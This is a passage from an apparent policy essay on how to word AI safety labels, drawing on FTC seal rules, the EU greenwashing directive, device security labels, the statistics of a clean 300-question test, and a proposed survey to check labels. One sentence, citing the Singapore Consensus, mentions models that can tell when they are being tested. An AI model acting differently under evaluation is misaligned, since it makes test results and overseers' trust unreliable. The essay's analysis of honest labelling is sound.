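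But a missing warning is informative only if somebody has tested nearly every system. Imagine 100 AI systems on sale, 20 of which would fail a safety test. A regulator tests 40 at random and puts warnings on the eight that fail. Of the 92 systems without a warning, 60 have never been tested, and 12 of those would fail. A customer who assumed that every system without a warning had passed would be wrong about all 60. In the German experiment on AI images, labels on some images made people slightly more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones, so some customers would probably make this mistake.

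Chrome can also easily decide when to warn, because a connection is either encrypted or it isn't. With AI, someone would have to decide how many bad answers, and how serious, justify a warning. Developers have little reason to put warnings on their own products, so an authority would need the power to make them do it. The warnings about a flattering chatbot also had much weaker effects than the full-page browser warning, which people could not miss.

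### Naming what was checked

The FTC's Green Guides, which cover environmental marketing claims, include a rule on seals that would suit AI labels well. According to eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, a seal that does not convey its basis probably implies that a product is good for the environment in general. Companies can hardly ever prove this, so the FTC tells them not to use such seals. Even with outside certification, a company needs evidence for every claim that the seal reasonably communicates to customers, so it is not enough for the certified claim itself to be true.

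The FTC's *Green Certification Examples* shows businesses a good seal beside a bad one. Both contain the words "Green", "xyz Institute" and "Approved", but the good one also lists "Biodegradable", "Recyclable" and "Compostable". The FTC accepts the good seal if the list is accurate, and warns that the other may be deceptive. Based on the FTC's experiment, even the good seal would probably mislead fewer people without the word "Green".

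The guides also give an example of a narrower check, in which an imaginary certifier called EarthSmart has confirmed only that a product gives off fewer chemicals in use. A globe with the word "EarthSmart" would suggest far-reaching benefits, but the FTC would accept "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage". An AI label that followed this example would replace "AI Safety Certified" with something like "Refused requests to write computer viruses in tests by the XYZ Institute".

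In another of the guides' examples, a lighting company belongs to an "EcoFriendly" association and displays its seal, but the association has never evaluated the company's lamps. The company has to add that the seal indicates membership only. An AI company that displayed the logo of a safety organisation it had joined, without a similar note, would give the false impression that the organisation had evaluated its products.

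Naming the attribute has better experimental support than any other remedy, but developers run dozens of safety tests on a model, and a label has room for only two or three results. The FTC's guides address this difficulty with the example of a window cleaner whose seal reads "Environment Approved". An independent certifier granted the seal after evaluating 35 environmental attributes, but the agency still considers it likely to be deceptive. The FTC suggests adding the words "Virtually all products impact the environment" and the address of a web page that lists the attributes. The web page only adds detail, because the words on the bottle have to prevent the misunderstanding by themselves.

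An AI safety label might read "All AI models make mistakes, some of them dangerous", followed by a link to the list of tests. This would probably work less well than naming a few attributes because, like the disclaimer on dietary supplements, it is accurate but general. Readers would have to work out what it means for the particular product.

An issuer also can't rely on people to follow a link. In 2015, FTC staff warned five providers of environmental seals, and 28 businesses that used them, that the seals might be deceptive, though the FTC took no enforcement action at the time. The staff told the providers that a clickable logo was probably not enough, because people may see it as just another graphic on the page.

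The guides have not changed since 2012. The FTC began a review in 2022 and asked for public comments on updating them, but Greenbaum (2026), in *It Isn't Easy Being Green*, described the review as "currently stalled". The agency still relies on the existing text. In December 2026 it supported several oil companies that the District of Columbia has sued over their advertising, arguing that the District's case departed from the guides (Newsroom America, *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case*, 2026). According to the FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, the companies' "cleaner" and "greener" claims about particular products are not deceptive because the companies qualified them. The guides cover only environmental claims, but they interpret a ban on deceptive advertising that also applies to AI products.

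### Making the check as broad as the claim

An issuer could extend the check instead of narrowing the label's wording. If people take "safe" to cover privacy, dangerous advice and fair treatment, the issuer would test all three before using the word. The advantage over a qualifier is that people who never read the small print would still be right about what the label covers.

Recent European Union rules work partly in this way. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, a company may use a broad word without explanation only if it can show officially recognised excellent performance relevant to the whole claim. For example, the best official energy rating can justify "energy efficient". The EU Ecolabel, which takes account of a product's entire life cycle, can justify "green", but not "biodegradable" unless the criteria for that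 product cover biodegradability. It cannot justify "sustainable" by itself, because that word also concerns social matters such as working conditions.

A company that cannot meet this standard must explain the claim clearly in the same place. For example, instead of "climate-friendly packaging", it could say that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) repeats earlier advice that a company with no space to specify a claim should generally not make it. AI companies that followed this advice would not use a badge too small to fit its qualifier.

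The directive also bans private sustainability labels unless they are backed by a certification scheme that publishes its requirements, withdraws the label from companies that break them, and has an independent third party monitor compliance. Rules like these might have prevented some of TRUSTe's failures. They make the certified claim more reliable, but they do not require the label to state that claim. A certified label may use broad words such as "green" without explaining them, because the directive does not count them as generic claims on such labels.

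The Commission adds that such a label can still break the general law against misleading practices. CosmeticOBS, reporting remarks by an official of the French consumer authority, gives the example of a company supporting environmental claims with a label that guarantees only that a product contains nothing harmful to human health.

It is too early to know whether the directive has reduced overreading. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, calls it stricter and more prescriptive than the previous law, while Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, points out that companies have no clear way to prove their claims. Enforcement may also be lenient at first. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes common understanding by national consumer protection authorities* (2026), national authorities agreed to allow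 for problems such as unsold stock and, in those cases, to prefer preventive measures to sanctions. The directive's label rules cover environmental and social characteristics, so they probably do not apply to a label about a chatbot's dangerous answers, though they might apply to one about equal treatment.

For AI, the main difficulty is that no available test is broad enough to justify the word "safe". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for benchmarks that close the gap between reliability in tests and in real use. Both are still research goals, so testers cannot yet sell such evaluations or benchmarks to developers. Adding more tests of the existing kind would cover more topics but not solve either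 problem.

If an issuer finds that most readers wrongly believe a test covered languages other than English, testing those languages may be easier than correcting the belief.

### Grades and layers

A layered label gives everyone a simple sign and offers more detail to those who want it. A graded label shows how well a product did or how thoroughly someone checked it. With either type, labelers don't have to choose between a vague badge and a long report. Labels for connected devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, already provide examples to follow.

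Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has run a four-level labelling scheme for such devices since 2020. At the lowest level, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no default password shared by every unit. At the second, the manufacturer also declares that it followed secure design practices. At the third, an approved laboratory examines the device's software, and at the fourth, the laboratory also tries to break into the device. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise each other's labels.

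The US Cyber Trust Mark has a single level. A qualifying device would carry the mark and a QR code. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), the code would lead to information such as how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set up the device safely.

Shoppers cannot use the American Cyber Trust Mark yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the programme in March 2024 and conditionally approved 11 companies to administer the labels. UL Solutions then withdrew as lead administrator (FCC, January 2026), and in April the FCC (2026) chose ioXt Alliance to replace it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, reported in late October that testing requirements were still unsettled. The FCC has proposed that manufacturers renew each certification every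 three years, and is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and security cameras. The public can comment until 23 December 2026.

The renewal period would matter even more for AI, because an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while a camera's software may change a few times a year. If the label named the version, readers could at least tell when it had gone out of date.

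People see the details behind the QR code only if they look for them, and there is little sign that they do. Chrome users rarely opened the site information panel, and a health claim on the front of a package made shoppers less likely to read the back. The top layer therefore has to include whatever most readers need to know. The lower layers are still useful to journalists, researchers and competitors, who can expose a misleading badge.

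Grades can mislead in a different way, because people can mistake the thoroughness of the check for the quality of the product. A camera at Singapore's lowest level may be as secure as one at the highest, but no laboratory has examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a similar scale for audits of AI companies. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

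Such a scale would help a regulator or an insurer decide how much to rely on an audit, but it could badly mislead the public. Suppose auditors spend two weeks at Company A, give the audit Level 1 and find no serious problems. Other auditors have deep access to Company B for a year, give the audit Level 3 and find four serious problems. A customer who saw only "Level 1" and "Level 3" would probably think Company B was safer. Nobody seems to have tested this, but readers of the FDA's letter grades similarly judged the quality of the food by the quality of the evidence. An assurance level should therefore appear with the auditors' findings or stay out of advertising.

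### Writing for experts

If the public is likely to misread a safety result, a developer could send it only to regulators, large customers and researchers. These readers can handle long documents and know to ask which version was tested and how, so the developer would not need to summarize dozens of tests in one word.

Reporting standards would make such documents more useful. Researchers proposed one, STREAM, in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It initially covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it have to report what each test measured, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions, and they can use a three-page template to do so. With this information, an outsider can judge whether a test was rigorous. The experts considered these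 details important, but nobody has shown that readers of the completed template reach better conclusions.

Experts overread too, as the surveys of physicians and pharmacists about FDA approval showed. Journalists and advertisers also relay expert documents to the public and may drop the conditions, as some coverage of the Mythos 5.2 sandbox test did. A developer that published no summary for ordinary readers would leave other people to write one.

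According to the European Commission, the advertising rules in European consumer law do not normally cover a sustainability report written for investors, but they apply once a company uses the report's contents to promote itself to consumers. AI companies could treat system cards the same way. A card could stay technical, but any sentence taken from it for a sales page would have to make sense to customers without the rest of the card.

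### A clean result in 300 trials

An invented example shows how much wording can matter. A pharmacy has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. In November 2026, the XYZ Institute asks version 2.1 of the chatbot 300 separate questions in English about common medicines. Pharmacists read every answer and find none that could seriously harm someone.

This does not show that the failure rate is zero. Let p be the chance of a dangerous answer to one question. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers to n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

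(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 questions, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If customers asked a million similar questions, the test result would be compatible with up to 10,000 dangerous answers.

The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower or even zero. But a test of this size that finds no failures cannot distinguish a very safe chatbot from a moderately safe one. A chatbot that gave one dangerous answer in every 1,000 would still have a 74 per cent chance of giving none in 300 questions. To lower the limit to one dangerous answer in a million, the institute would need about three million questions without a failure.

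The bound also relies on assumptions that a real test might not meet. If the institute had asked 30 different questions ten times each, and the chatbot always gave equivalent answers to the same question, there would be only 30 independent results, and the bound would rise to 9.5 per cent. If the pharmacists noticed only 80 per cent of dangerous answers, the bound would instead be about 1.2 per cent. And if customers ask harder questions than the institute did, the bound can't be relied on for their questions.

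The developer could also have tested several versions and published only the best result. Suppose it tested five versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Each would have a 22 per cent chance of a clean result, but the chance of at least one clean result among the five would be 72 per cent. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the developer tested.

### Four ways to publish the result

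The pharmacy could present the test as a shield with the words "AI Safety Tested", as the grade "Safety: A", or as the bare number "0 serious failures in 300 tests". It could also write a scoped sentence, followed by a short one about the upper bound:

*The XYZ Institute found no dangerous answers when it asked version 2.1 of this chatbot 300 separate questions in English about common medicines in November 2026, but it did not test long conversations, other languages or later versions. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.*

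Nobody has tested these four labels against each other. The table separates experimental findings on similar signals from predictions about how customers would read these labels.

| Form | Tested on similar signals | Extrapolated to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | Labels for "trustworthy AI" raised trust in imaginary systems | Many readers would think it was safe in ways nobody tested, such as keeping their questions private |
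| Grade | People trusted AI products more when a label showed a higher level, and letter grades for health claims affected views of the food itself | Readers would expect a chatbot with an A to be accurate and helpful too |
| Bare number | No close equivalent | Many readers would conclude that it never gives dangerous answers |
| Scoped sentence | Naming an attribute reduced unstated inferences from "green", and short explanations changed people's choice of drug | Fewer readers would infer untested qualities, but some would not finish reading |

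The bare number of failures may be the most deceptive of the short forms when people compare products, although it looks like the most honest. Suppose a rival chatbot gave one dangerous answer to 3,000 similar questions. "1 failure" sounds worse than "0 failures", but the rival's upper bound is about 0.16 per cent, roughly a sixth of the pharmacy's. Customers who compared only the numbers of failures would prefer the pharmacy's chatbot, even though the evidence for its safety is much weaker.

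The scoped sentence is probably the best of the four, but it is also the longest, and people who see it every day may stop reading it. Somebody will shorten it, so the pharmacy should decide in advance which part can stand alone. "No dangerous answers to 300 medicine questions" fits in a headline and includes the subject of the test. If there is room for more, "English only" would be more useful than "results may vary" because it would correct a specific mistake. The pharmacy should also avoid putting the sentence under a heading such as "Your safety comes first", since reassuring headings may have undermined the explanations of private browsing.

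The sentence about the upper bound is the least certain part. It gives readers a fact they are unlikely to work out themselves, but some might take "1 in 100" as the measured failure rate and trust the chatbot too little, so the pharmacy would have to test the wording.

### Testing a label before release

In the European Union, authorities and courts can decide what an average consumer would expect from a claim without commissioning a survey, according to the Commission. This spares them the expense, but an issuer should not be as confident in its own guesses. Google did run a large survey before choosing the word "Secure" for the padlock, but the survey favoured reassuring words, and people continued to misunderstand the icon.

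A better test would measure both what people learn from the label and what they wrongly infer from it. The pharmacy could recruit people who resemble its customers and show a randomly chosen half of them the chatbot's page with the label. The other half, the control group, would see the same page with only the words "Version 2.1" in the label's place. The label would appear at its real size, and the researchers would not point it out.

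Both groups would then say whether they believed five statements that the institute's test did not establish:

- The chatbot is unlikely to give dangerous advice in a long conversation.
- It is unlikely to give dangerous advice in Spanish.
- Later versions will be at least as safe as this one.
- It keeps customers' questions private.
- A government agency has approved it.

As in the FTC's study, the difference between the groups would show what the label added. The researchers should also include some statements that are true or express doubt, to account for people who agree with everything.

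Next, the people who saw the label would answer questions about the certified claim, such as which subject, language and version the institute tested. They would also say whether the chatbot could still give a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 questions on that subject. The right answer is yes, and their answers would show whether they understood the limits of a clean result. These questions have to come last because they draw attention to the label.

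The pharmacy would publish its pass mark before collecting any data. It might require at least 80 per cent of people who saw the label to identify what the institute tested. It might also require that the label raise belief in each of the five other statements by less than ten percentage points, judged by the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval.

Suppose 30 per cent of the control group believed each statement. With about 470 people in each group and unrelated answers to the different statements, a label that did not increase belief in any of them would have an 80 per cent chance of passing on all five. If 34 per cent of those who saw the label believed the chatbot kept questions private, the upper end of the interval would be about nine points, and the label would pass on that statement. If 46 per cent believed the chatbot was safe in Spanish, the label would clearly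 fail. The pharmacy could then make "English only" more prominent or ask the institute to test Spanish.

Ten points is a demanding standard. The best wording in the FTC's "green" study, which named only specific attributes, would have failed it because it still raised people's belief in unstated benefits by an average of 23 points. Some increase may be reasonable, since a chatbot that answers well in English is more likely than average to answer well in Spanish. The pharmacy could allow a larger increase for the statement about Spanish, but not for the one about government approval, which the institute's test gives no reason to expect. It should set these allowances before seeing people's answers.

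An outside researcher should run the test, because the pharmacy may sell more if customers overread the label. The researcher should test each revised label on new participants, and the pharmacy should report every version it tried. If a label really increased belief in a false statement by ten points, it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing on that statement by luck. If the pharmacy tried ten equally misleading labels, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass on that statement.
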